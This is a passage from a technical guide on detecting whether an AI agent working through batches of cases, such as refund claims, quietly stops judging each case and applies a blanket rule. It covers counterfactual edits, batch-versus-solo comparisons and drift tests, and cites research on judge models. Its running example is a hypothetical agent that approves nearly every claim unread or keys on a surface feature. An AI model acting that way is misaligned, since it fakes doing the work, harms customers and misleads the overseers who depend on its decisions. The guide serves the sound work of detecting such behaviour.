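The investigator can use a *decision tree* for this, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions that a program chooses to predict an outcome as well as possible. The investigator lists features that take no judgment to extract, such as the claim's length, the sum requested, whether there is a receipt, certain keywords and the claim's position in the batch. The tree should have only one or two questions, since a large tree could reproduce almost any set of decisions. With many features to choose from, even a small tree will fit some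 pattern by chance, so the investigator should fit it on half the claims and test its predictions on the other half.

Suppose 40 of the 200 claims have no receipt, and the tree has only one question, "Is there a receipt?". The agent denied 38 of those 40 claims and 2 of the 160 with receipts. The tree therefore correctly predicts 95% of the agent's denials and 98.75% of its approvals, a balanced accuracy of 97%. The agent that approved 197 claims made only three denials, which are too few to fit a tree and quicker to read directly.

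The investigator then measures how well the same question predicts the *reviewers'* decisions. Of the 40 claims without receipts, the reviewers denied 20 and accepted the other 20, which had matching bank statements. They also denied 20 claims that had receipts. The question predicts their decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%. The agent's decisions have followed the presence of a receipt far more closely than the policy justifies.

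The 97% means little without that comparison. If the policy had said to refuse every claim without a receipt, the question would predict the reviewers' decisions about as well, and the agent would have been following the policy. A fair comparison also requires fitting a second tree to the reviewers' decisions, because a different shallow feature might predict them equally well.

In essay marking, a correlation between length and a model's scores can misleadingly suggest that the model rewards length if nobody checks the human scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.42 between essay length and language models' scores, compared with 0.73 between length and human scores. The models' scores therefore depended less on length, or on things that go with it, than the human scores did.

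In the same work, controlling for length lowered the median correlation between the models' scores and the human ones from 0.53 to 0.36, but the correlation stayed positive for every model. The models were responding to something besides length that people also valued. The investigator can run a similar check on the refund batch by looking only at the 40 claims without receipts. If the agent denied 19 of the 20 bad claims and 19 of the 20 good ones, it made no distinction between them once the receipt was missing.

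The investigator can also test likely rules directly. *JudgeSense* tested simple rules on its own benchmark to make sure that a judge couldn't pass without judgment. Always choosing answer A was right 50% of the time, choosing the longer text 48% to 51%, and choosing the passage that shared more words with the query 54%. The developers had to balance the items to keep these scores near chance, because human annotators had preferred the longer response in about 70% of the usable comparisons. Ordinary work isn't balanced this way, so simple rules will often do better than chance on it.

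A decision tree can find only rules that use the features it was given. If the agent denies claims written in broken English, and no feature measures that, the agent's decisions will look unpredictable.

### When careful work looks uniform

Uniform batches produce the worst false alarms. If all 200 claims in a batch are good, a careful agent approves them all, so its decisions have zero entropy and a longest run of 200. Their mutual information with the reviewers' decisions is also zero, because the reviewers' decisions don't vary. Cohen's kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to language models, had a set of annotations that all had the same label, and it reports kappa for that set as undefined rather than as perfect agreement.

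**Skewed base rates** are a milder form of the problem. If only 1% of claims deserve denial, a careful agent denies three or fewer claims in a batch of 200 about 86% of the time, and even perfect decisions have only about 0.08 bits of entropy. The investigator should compare the agent's entropy with the reviewers' rather than with a fixed minimum. The base rate must also come from the same batch, because last month's 20% may not apply after the shop recalls a faulty product and receives a hundred valid claims for it.

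**Score compression**, the bunching of marks towards the middle of the scale, lowers entropy without necessarily removing judgment. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* observed it in language models' essay scores. Suppose reviewers spread essays evenly over a six-point scale, while an agent gives 3 to every essay they scored from 1 to 3 and 4 to all the rest. The entropy is 1 bit for the agent's marks and 2.58 bits for the reviewers'. But the mutual information between the two sets of marks is also 1 bit, so all the variation in the agent's marks follows the quality of the essays. An agent that chose between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin would have the same entropy but almost no mutual information.

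## Changing the facts of a case to see whether the decision changes

The most direct way to test whether a decision depends on a fact is to change the fact and run the agent again. If the shop's agent approved a refund for an item returned after 20 days, the investigator can change 20 to 45, which exceeds the shop's 30-day limit, and see whether the agent now denies the refund. This works even when every claim in the original batch is valid, because the edits create the invalid claims that the batch lacks.

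### The procedure

A *decisive edit* is a change to a case that should change the decision, and an *irrelevant edit* is one that should not. The investigator needs both, because an agent that changes its decision after a decisive edit might do so after any edit.

For the refund batch, the investigator picks 30 claims at random from those that both the agent and the reviewers approved. A bad claim that the agent wrongly approved wouldn't help, because making it worse doesn't change the right decision. Each chosen claim then gets one edit of each kind, for example:

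| Original claim | Decisive edit | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Item returned after 20 days | Returned after 45 days | Returned after 12 days |
| Receipt for the returned kettle | Receipt for a toaster instead | Receipt for the kettle and a toaster |
| Receipt attached | No proof of purchase | Matching bank statement instead of the receipt |

Reviewers then decide the edited claims without knowing which edits were meant to be decisive. An edit counts as decisive only if they deny the claim, and as irrelevant only if they still approve it. This step can remove many edits. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models that judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Three annotators confirmed 246 of 288 decisive edits but only 96 of 190 irrelevant ones. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States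 in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), annotators found that 88% of 100 edited pieces of evidence supported the intended answer. If 12% of the shop's 30 decisive edits were similarly faulty, a perfect agent would seem to miss three or four of them.

The edited claims go into new batches, with only one version of each claim per batch so that the agent can't compare them. Each batch contains all 30 chosen claims in their original positions, ten with a decisive edit, ten with an irrelevant edit and ten unedited. The versions rotate between batches, so three batches are enough for every claim to appear once in each form. The other 170 claims stay the same, and the number of bad claims per batch rises only from 40 to 50.

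Running the agent on unedited copies shows how often its decision changes when the case hasn't. The *flip rate* is the share of cases whose decision differs between two conditions, and the rate for edited claims means little unless it is compared with the rate for unedited copies. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran ten models five times each on the same 352 patient records before interpreting any edits. One model gave the same answer all five times on only 3.72% of the records, so they dropped it from the audit.

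### Reading the four outcomes

| Flips on decisive edits | Flips on irrelevant edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Judgment |
| Few | Few | A constant rule |
| Many | Many | Noise, or attention to the wrong facts |
| Few | Many | A surface rule |

The unedited copies distinguish the two explanations in the third row. An agent that denies a fifth of claims at random would deny about 6 of the 30 in every version, including the unedited one. An agent that follows the policy but also denies claims when the customer is rude would change its decisions after decisive edits and after irrelevant edits to the customer's tone, but not on the unedited copies.

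The receipt agent from the previous section belongs in the last row. It would ignore a change from 20 days to 45, but deny a valid claim if a bank statement replaced the receipt. If none of the irrelevant edits changed the receipt, the same agent would appear to follow a constant rule. Some of the irrelevant edits should therefore test whichever surface rule the investigator suspects.

Combining the two rates into one score loses this information. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the same verdict keeps it after 100% of irrelevant edits and changes it after 0% of decisive ones. For a judge that changes its verdict after every edit, the rates are 0% and 100%, so both judges average 50%.

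### How much 30 edits can show

Suppose the shop's agent changes 1 of its 30 decisions after decisive edits. The observed flip rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the rate *p* at which one flip or none would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)³⁰ + 30p(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 17%.

The interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. Its lower end is the flip rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one flip. Even the upper end is far below what a careful agent would achieve, and the result is consistent with the original batch, in which the agent denied 7.5% of the bad claims.

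A single flipped decision isn't evidence that the agent noticed the edit, since the decision might also have flipped on an unedited copy. To check, the investigator can run several claims both ways, once with the decisive edit and once unedited, and compare the results claim by claim. If six claims flip only after the edit and none flip only on the unedited repeat, chance would produce such a one-sided split only about 3% of the time.

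With no flips at all in 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. An agent that reacts to 9.5% of decisive edits has a 0.905³⁰, or 5%, chance of showing none. To exclude a given rate *p* with 95% confidence when no decision flips, the investigator needs *n* edits such that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05:

| Flip rate to exclude | Edits needed if none flip |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

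If one of the edits changes the decision, ruling out a 5% rate takes 93 edits instead of 59. The shop rarely needs that much precision, because an agent that judges 5% of its claims and approves the rest unread has still applied a blanket rule to nearly the whole batch. Thirty edits are enough to tell such an agent from a careful one.

These tests are less effective at finding partial neglect. Even if all 30 decisions flip, the agent could still be missing nearly 10% of decisive edits. An agent that judges the first 160 claims and approves the last 40 would flip about 24 of the 30 decisions, which might pass for ordinary carelessness. The positions of the misses are more informative than their number. If six of the 30 claims are among the last 40 in the batch, there is about a 1 in 594,000 chance that six randomly scattered misses would land on exactly those claims.

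### Where the method comes from

Two papers from 2020 established the method for language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from software testing in a toolkit called CheckList. Its *invariance tests* make a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. Its *directional expectation tests* make a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. One commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

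For both kinds of test, reviewers need to know only how an edit should affect the answer, not the right answer for the original text. The shop's reviewers therefore need to look at only the 30 chosen claims and their edits, instead of all 200.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to items from ten existing tests, usually to change the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. An agent that approves everything would pass none of the shop's sets, because it would get the decisive edit wrong each time. For most of the ten tests, an edit took one to three minutes to write.

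The contrast sets exposed what looks like a surface rule in a program that analyses grammar. The program had to decide whether a phrase belonged with a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the "with" phrase describes the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it describes the talks. The program scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test but passed only 17.3% of the contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it relied mostly on whether the verb or the noun had the stronger affinity to "with", regardless of what followed.

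"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" reports that people scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, which suggests that the edits were not simply harder. The paper cautions that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but cannot show that it has none, because nobody can write every relevant edit. For example, an agent that reacts to every change of date may still ignore receipts.

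### Results with language-model judges and agents

Recent experiments have found models that far too often keep the same decision when an edited fact should change it. None of these experiments gave a model a batch of cases to work through, so they measured insensitivity to the facts of single cases, not whether a model silently replaces case-by-case judgment with a blanket rule across many cases.

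Chen and colleagues tested seven judges with both decisive and irrelevant edits. A decisive edit might change "some" to "all" or delete "may", so that the claim went beyond its evidence. Each judge gave a score, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them on only 31.9% of decisive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on decisive edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. On irrelevant edits alone, Llama 4 Scout would have looked like one of the two best judges.

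AI systems that review research papers showed no detectable sensitivity to faulty reasoning. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) took 133 papers and made 391 versions with a flaw in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support, and 540 with only superficial changes, such as British spelling. None of the 12 reviewing systems reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the superficial changes in its score, tone or attention to soundness. To confirm that the test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial one that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and it passed on all three measures. The 12 systems used models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1.

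The newest agents do much better on a simpler task. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as delete a folder that the user described as empty. In some runs, the folder's record showed that it contained one item. Among 27 older agents that reliably acted when the user was right, the average agent still acted in 28% of runs when the user was wrong. The newest Claude and GPT models never did. This shows that they can act on a decisive fact in a single request, but they might still fail to check 200 records in a row.

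### Variants of the test

**Removing the evidence** is the simplest variant because it needs no new text. The investigator deletes the receipt and any other proof of purchase, or the whole body of the claim. An agent that still approves the claim can't have relied on the missing material, unless the same information appears elsewhere. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that language models often kept their verdict on a claim after the supporting evidence was removed, and attributed this partly to knowledge from training. That explanation wouldn't apply to the shop's agent, which can't have learned in training whether a particular customer kept a receipt.

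If the agent does change its decision, the result is harder to interpret, because a claim with a missing body is itself unusual. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a test of moral judgments about images, replaced some images with a grey patch. It treats a changed verdict as a sign of sensitivity to the input, but not as proof of how the model reached its original verdict, because the patch makes the input unusual.

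The investigator should compare the agent's decisions, not its stated reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that removed news articles one at a time from the material used for 354 forecasts and reran the original prompts as a control. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the model's written reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its forecasts (0.215).

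**Swapping the bodies of two claims** tests whether the agent decides by something other than their contents, such as the filename or the position in the batch. The investigator exchanges the contents of an approved claim and a denied one but leaves the filenames and positions alone. If the agent judges the contents, the two decisions will switch too. The text is genuine, so it shouldn't read oddly, provided the names and claim numbers still match. The method needs both approved and denied claims, and the shop's agent denied only three.

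Editing a case in both directions shows whether an agent is reluctant to give one particular decision. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 493 pairs of answers to medical questions. One answer in each pair was written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The model passed the answer meant to pass and failed the one meant to fail in only 37.7% of pairs. In the rest it must have passed both, failed both or got them backwards. An investigator should count these outcomes separately, because passing both suggests a default of approval, while getting them backwards suggests confusion. A small model also wrote the answers, and Bagaria and colleagues accept that faulty ones may explain some of the failures.

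They also **changed the criterion** and left the answers alone. When they reversed its meaning, the judge reversed its verdict on 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The shop could do the same with a single edit, by extending its return window from 30 days to 60 and leaving the claims alone. The right decision would then change for every claim whose only fault is that the item was returned after 31 to 60 days.

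### What can go wrong

An edit can make a case contradict itself. If the edited form lists a return after 45 days but the customer's letter still mentions "three weeks", a careful agent might deny the claim because of the mismatch, and a careless one might read only the letter. The investigator has to change the fact everywhere it appears. When Dycke and Gurevych inserted flaws into research papers, they changed the text, tables and captions to match each flaw. Their annotators judged 91.3% of the edits plausible, but only 79.4% minimal.

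Some edits change two facts when the investigator meant to change one. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) used ChatGPT to write patient descriptions that should not affect urgency, and had to remove medically relevant details that it had included. One remaining pair was meant to vary how far patients lived from the hospital, but one version also had them arriving within ten minutes of their first symptoms, which could matter medically.

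Edits meant to be irrelevant can also change a sentence's meaning. Chen and colleagues padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't support. In the first set of 46 padded sentences, 67.4% made a different claim from the original, according to most annotators. Rewriting the prompt for the model that produced the edits three times didn't fix the problem. A program that rejected edits containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%.

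A decisive edit may also happen to change the feature that the surface rule checks. If all 30 decisive edits removed the receipt and left no other proof, the receipt agent would correctly deny nearly every claim and appear to be using judgment. Decisive edits should therefore cover every condition in the policy. The investigator can test a suspected keyword by writing two sentences that contain it but have opposite meanings. Zhang found that some topics moved GPT-4o mini's urgency scores in the same direction whether the description was favourable or unfavourable, which suggests that the model reacted to the words and not to their meaning.

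In other cases, changing one fact isn't enough to change the decision. An otherwise excellent essay may deserve the same grade after an edit introduces one weak argument. Dycke and Gurevych accept that a real reviewer may care more about a paper's lack of novelty than about a flaw in its reasoning, so they compared averages over many papers. To detect smaller reactions, the investigator can choose borderline cases or ask for a score out of 100 instead of a pass or fail. The refund policy largely avoids this problem because breaking any one condition is enough for denial.

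The decision may also stay the same because the agent didn't see the edited fact or didn't understand it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, older agents went ahead in 65% of runs when a search returned one matching reservation and a note that there were two, compared with 24% when the search listed both. Small changes in wording can be difficult too. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the distinction between "none" and "not all" among the problems its search agent has yet to solve. Before blaming a blanket rule, the investigator should confirm, as with planted cases, that the agent's model reacts to the same edit when given only that claim.

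### Why changing a patient's sex or race is a different test

Many audits of medical AI look for bias by changing only a patient's sex, race or insurance and checking whether the model's urgency rating changes. These are all irrelevant edits, so the correct flip rate is zero. A model that rated every patient as moderately urgent would pass, so passing doesn't show whether the model used the patient's symptoms. To test that, the investigator has to change a symptom or vital sign enough to change the correct rating.

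If repeat runs are stable, a high flip rate in such an audit shows that something other than the symptoms affects the ratings. But Aljohani and colleagues note that some background details, such as an ambulance crew's advance warning or a recent hospital stay, can be legitimate evidence of urgency. They therefore base their overall measure of bias only on details such as race, language and housing, which should not affect the rating when the symptoms stay the same.

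## Comparing decisions on the same case alone, in batches and on repeat

An agent that follows a blanket rule makes the same decisions on every run, so a careful agent may well look less consistent because its decisions on borderline claims vary. If a careful agent denied each of 20 of the shop's 200 claims half the time and always decided the rest the same way, two runs would differ on about 10 claims, or 5% of the batch.

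Language models that act as judges can also be consistent without judging well. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores followed human ratings less closely. *Reliability without Validity* compares repeat runs with runs that swap the order of two answers. On the benchmark JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally consistent across repeat runs, at 0.979 and 0.978 out of 1. After the swap, Qwen changed 36.7% of its verdicts and Gemini changed 2.0%.

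Repeated runs of the same case still provide a baseline for random variation, as they do for edited cases. To learn more, the investigator has to change what surrounds the case without changing the case itself.

### What each comparison can reveal

| Comparison | What changes for a claim | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same batch again | Nothing | Random variation |
| Same claims in a new order | Its position and the order of the others | A default that begins partway through the batch |
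| Same position, new neighbours | The other claims | Decisions that depend on the company a claim keeps, such as a quota |
| The claim on its own | The whole batch disappears | Judgment that the agent has but did not use in the batch |

Reordering helps detect an agent that judges the first 160 claims and approves the last 40. If the investigator reverses the batch, the agent will deny about 8 of the claims that were last, which it approved before. It will also approve about 8 bad claims that it denied before. The total number of denials barely changes, but they still fall only in the first 160 positions, which now hold different claims.

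An agent that approves everything would show no changes in the first three comparisons, so only the fourth can expose it. Suppose that, given each claim in a fresh session, the same model denies 34 of the 40 bad claims and wrongly denies 10 of the 160 good ones. In the batch, it denied only 3 claims. The model could tell most of the bad claims from the good ones, so inability doesn't explain its approvals in the batch. The comparison doesn't show why it didn't use that ability, which bears on whether the behaviour is reward hacking.

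The comparison also works without reference decisions, since the model's batch decisions can be checked against its own solo decisions. A random sample of 50 claims would be enough here. The model would deny about 11 of them when judging them one at a time and, at most, one or two when judging them in the batch.

If the model had also denied only 3 of the 40 bad claims when it judged each one alone, batching would not explain the errors. The model might misunderstand the policy or approve refunds by default, whatever the workload.

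For a fair comparison, the solo runs should use the same model, instruction, policy, tools and answer format as the batch. The investigator should run each claim alone several times. The sample must also include claims that the model approves when it judges them alone. If it included only claims that the model had denied once, decisions could change only to approval, and ordinary variation between runs would look like a drift towards approval.

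### How much ordinary batching changes decisions

Even a model that tries to judge every case may decide a case differently in a batch than alone. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave models 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, marking short science answers, and guessing a review's star rating. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters did all three tasks, and four with 14 to 32 billion did the first two. Each model judged every item alone and then in random batches of 25.

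Xie and Alanwar call a model's verdicts *separable* if the verdict on an item never depends on the other items in the prompt, their order or the item's own position. If Yᵢ(c) is the verdict on item *i* in context *c*, separability means that

Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item *i* and any two contexts *c* and *c′*.

For yes-or-no decisions, let pᵢ be the probability that item *i* gets a "yes" in a random batch. Two independent batches disagree if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, so the probability of a flip is

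pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

An item that gets a "yes" in half of all batches flips 50% of the time, and an item that gets a "yes" in a tenth of batches flips 18% of the time. The expected flip rate is the average of these rates over all items. It is zero only if the decisions are separable, which they also are under a constant rule.

None of the models was separable, meaning that their decisions on an item depended partly on the other items in the batch. On harm and marking, putting the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the smaller models' decisions, while renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. New batches changed 6% to 15% of the larger models' decisions. Star ratings were much easier to judge, and new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of those decisions.

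One answer shows how arbitrary the changes can be. A student had correctly written that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third, with high confidence each time.

To find out how the other items in a batch affect a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item and edited the preceding text. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and marking, and replacing only the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%. The two effects overlap, since replacing both together changed no more than 22%. The first item, which the model judges before writing any other verdict, was less sensitive to reshuffling the other items than later items were.

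The models in this experiment answered every item in one response and had no files to skip. The experiment measured how the other items in a batch affect a verdict, not whether a model stops judging each case individually. Its results are a useful baseline for detection because a flip rate of 10% or 20% between batches can be normal.

### Why accuracy hardly moves

Despite these flips, the models separated good items from bad about as well when they judged items in batches as when they judged them alone. Xie and Alanwar measured this with *AUROC*, the probability that a model scores a random positive item, such as a harmful comment, above a random negative one. For the smaller models on harm and marking, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010.

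Part of the explanation is that flips in opposite directions cancel. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two runs, and e₁₂ is the share of cases that both runs get wrong, then for yes-or-no decisions

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Suppose an agent gets 20 of 200 claims wrong in each of two batches, and 10 of the errors are the same. It is 90% accurate both times, but 10% of its decisions have changed. With no errors in common, 20% would have changed.

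Small shifts in a model's scores also flip a surprising number of decisions. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as a score that the batch nudges up or down before the model compares it with a cut-off. If the nudges account for a share *D* of the variance in scores, and the cut-off is at the median, two batches disagree on a share

arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

of the cases. Nudges that account for only 1% of the variance flip 4.5% of decisions, and at 10% they flip 14.4%. AUROC falls roughly in proportion to *D* itself, so it barely registers a small *D*.

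This helps to reconcile the experiment with much more favourable findings on batching. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy at batches of 100 was within 2 percentage points of accuracy on single tweets, and batching cut token costs by over 80%. The researchers conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models.

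Both results can be true because Pipal and colleagues measured accuracy, not how many labels changed. If batching makes 110 right labels wrong and 90 wrong labels right in a set of 1,000, accuracy falls by 2 points while 200 labels change. They also ran each condition once, with one shuffle of the tweets, so they couldn't see how labels varied between batches. The tasks and models differed too, and their labels may have been more stable. Their published outputs would let someone count the changes.

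They defend the loss of accuracy as smaller than the disagreement between their human coders, which ranged from 6% to 21%. This comparison is too generous to batching, because disagreement counts every tweet on which two coders differ, while the loss of accuracy is a net figure in which tweets that batching corrects offset tweets it newly gets wrong. It would be fairer to compare the coders' disagreement with the flip rate, the share of tweets whose label changes under batching.

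Errors that cancel out may not matter to a researcher who wants the overall share of tweets on a topic, but they matter to a customer whose refund depends on which other claims happened to be in the batch.

Batching can also reduce accuracy. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, score translations. Its correlation with human scores fell from 0.613 for single translations to 0.340 in batches of two. Measures of ranking quality can miss changes in decisions. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that five scoring models with almost equal ranking quality kept quite different passages after a reshuffle, with overlaps of 0.66 to 0.84.

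### Separating a blanket rule from ordinary batch effects

The shop's agent denied 44 claims when it judged them one at a time and 3 when it judged them in the batch. If those 3 are among the 44, then 41 of 200 decisions changed, a flip rate of 20.5%. That rate alone would not be enough to detect the agent, because it is barely above the normal range. Xie and Alanwar found that decisions made in a random batch of 25 differed from single-item decisions on 10.9% to 19.8% of items in harm and marking.

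The direction of the changes is more informative. All 41 went from denial to approval. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, call the difference between the two directions the *net shift*, and use *McNemar's exact test* to check whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. If *b* decisions changed one way and *c* the other, with *b* the smaller number, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

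p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from i = 0 to b,

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. For 0 and 41 it is 2/2⁴¹, or about one in a trillion.

A one-sided shift still does not prove that an agent is applying a blanket rule. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them individually and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. Its threshold for flagging was higher in batches, but it still distinguished harmful comments from harmless ones. Ordinary shifts also do not always favour the more common answer. In Hida and colleagues' test of literature screening, batching moved one model's share of inclusions towards the middle.

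To tell reluctance from a blanket rule, the investigator can look at the *clear denials*, the claims that the model denies in, say, all ten solo runs. An agent that has only become more reluctant to deny claims should give up the borderline denials first and keep most of the clear ones, while an agent that approves every claim loses both. Xie and Alanwar found that items a model was unsure about when judging them alone flipped between batches 14% to 38% of the time, while items it was sure about flipped 6% to 21% of the time. Losing nine-tenths of the clear denials is far above either range.

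The table compares the shop's agent with three invented ones. Each denies 44 claims when it sees them one at a time, and 30 of those are clear denials.

| Agent in the batch | Claims denied | Denials lost | Denials gained | McNemar p | Clear denials kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, with ordinary batch effects | 46 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 27 of 30 |
| Judges, but is more reluctant to deny | 25 | 20 | 1 | 0.00002 | 23 of 30 |
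| Denies nearly every claim without a receipt | 40 | 26 | 22 | 0.67 | 15 of 30 |
| Approves 197 claims | 3 | 41 | 0 | 10⁻¹² | 3 of 30 |

McNemar's test misses the receipt agent because a surface rule can change decisions in both directions, and those changes can offset each other. The agent switches to approving bad claims that have receipts and denying good claims that lack them. The investigator can find this pattern by fitting a small decision tree to the changes instead of the decisions.

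The p-values also assume that each claim changes independently, which is doubtful when claims share a batch. Hida and colleagues warn that this assumption can make results look more certain than they are. A safer check uses several batches of different claims and treats each batch as one observation. If six batches are tested and all of them lose more denials than they gain, chance alone would make all six shift in the same direction, up or down, about 3% of the time.

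Some differences are legitimate. For example, two customers might submit the same receipt, and an agent can notice the duplicate only if it sees both claims. The investigator should set such cases aside before counting the differences.

### Testing for drift with position and batch size

A shift towards the default that grows as the batch goes on is stronger evidence that the agent stopped judging. To test for it, the investigator takes these steps:

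1. Run every claim alone several times and note which ones the model usually denies.
2. Shuffle the batch and run it in a fresh session. Repeat this with at least five different orders.
3. Divide each batch into quarters by position.
4. In each quarter, count how many of the claims that the model denies alone it also denies in the batch.

Suppose an agent judges the first 60 claims in a batch and approves the rest. Among the claims it judges, it still denies 90% of those it denies alone. Over five shuffles of the batch, each quarter contains about 55 claims that the agent denies alone. It will deny about 50 of those in the first quarter, 10 in the second and none after that. An agent that is only more reluctant to deny claims in a batch would lose denials about evenly across all four quarters. A constant rule would also lose them evenly, but it would lose nearly all of them.

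The shop's agent makes only three denials per run, too few to learn much from comparing quarters of the batch. The investigator can instead reorder the claims between runs and check which ones are denied. If the denials always fall within about the first fifteen positions, whichever claims are there, the agent probably judges only the start of the batch. If it denies the same three claims wherever they appear, something in those claims sets them apart.

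If the items in a batch aren't shuffled, the effect of a sorted order can look like drift. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had three models judge 21 items in one conversation, with the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' own earlier answers, but a careful judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. When Temkit alternated items that deserved "yes" and "no", the share of "no" answers showed no significant trend with position, although it was still higher than when the models judged single items.

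Temkit's main experiment also suggests that the ordinary influence of earlier verdicts does not build up over a long batch. Twelve models judged items alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, most of which leaned towards "yes" or "no". The usual verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons, and the average shift was about the same after 5 exchanges as after 50. If an agent's decisions keep moving towards the default throughout a shuffled batch of up to 50 items, this influence alone is therefore hard to accept as the explanation.

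The investigator can also vary the **batch size**, for instance giving the agent the 200 claims singly, in tens, in fifties and all at once. Batching ordinarily changes some decisions, even when the batches are small. Xie and Alanwar found that batches of five disagreed with single-item decisions on 9% to 16% of items, and batches of fifty on 12% to 23%. If the shop's agent keeps most of its clear denials in batches of fifty but almost none in a batch of 200, it has probably changed how it works between those two sizes.

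The clearest published example of this drift comes from GPT-4, now an old model. In *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024) used it to label forum posts as explicitly violent, implicitly violent or non-violent. As batches grew from 10 posts to 200, the share it labelled implicitly violent fell from 14% to 2%, and the explicitly violent share fell from 28% to 16%. The shift towards the non-violent label was therefore proportionally larger for subtle cases than for obvious ones. GPT-4 also labelled posts later in a batch as violent less often, but that trend was not statistically significant.

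GPT-4's mix of labels came closest to that of the human coders in batches of 50, not in the smallest batches. Some of the drift may have corrected a tendency to label too many posts as violent in small batches. Matter and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 had stopped judging the posts.

A sudden collapse at a large batch size can also have a technical cause. The two OpenAI models that Pipal and colleagues tested lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy in batches of 250 or more, and many of their answers were unreadable. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in literature screening for GPT-5 mini but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The investigator should check for missing, misnumbered or cut-off answers before concluding that the agent chose to use a default.

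### Voting and single-case runs

Taking the majority decision over many batch runs is a poor substitute for running each item alone. Xie and Alanwar found that majority votes over nine orders of the same batch still left 52% to 60% of the flips between batches, because reordering doesn't change which items are together. Even the majority over fifteen batches with different neighbours disagreed with the single-item decision on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Voting doesn't help against a constant rule, because an agent that approves everything gives the same decision in every run.

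Solo decisions are not always right. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the solo decision differed from the majority decision across the fifteen batches, the majority decision matched the human label more often. The investigator should therefore have reviewers check some of the claims whose decisions changed before calling the batch decisions errors.

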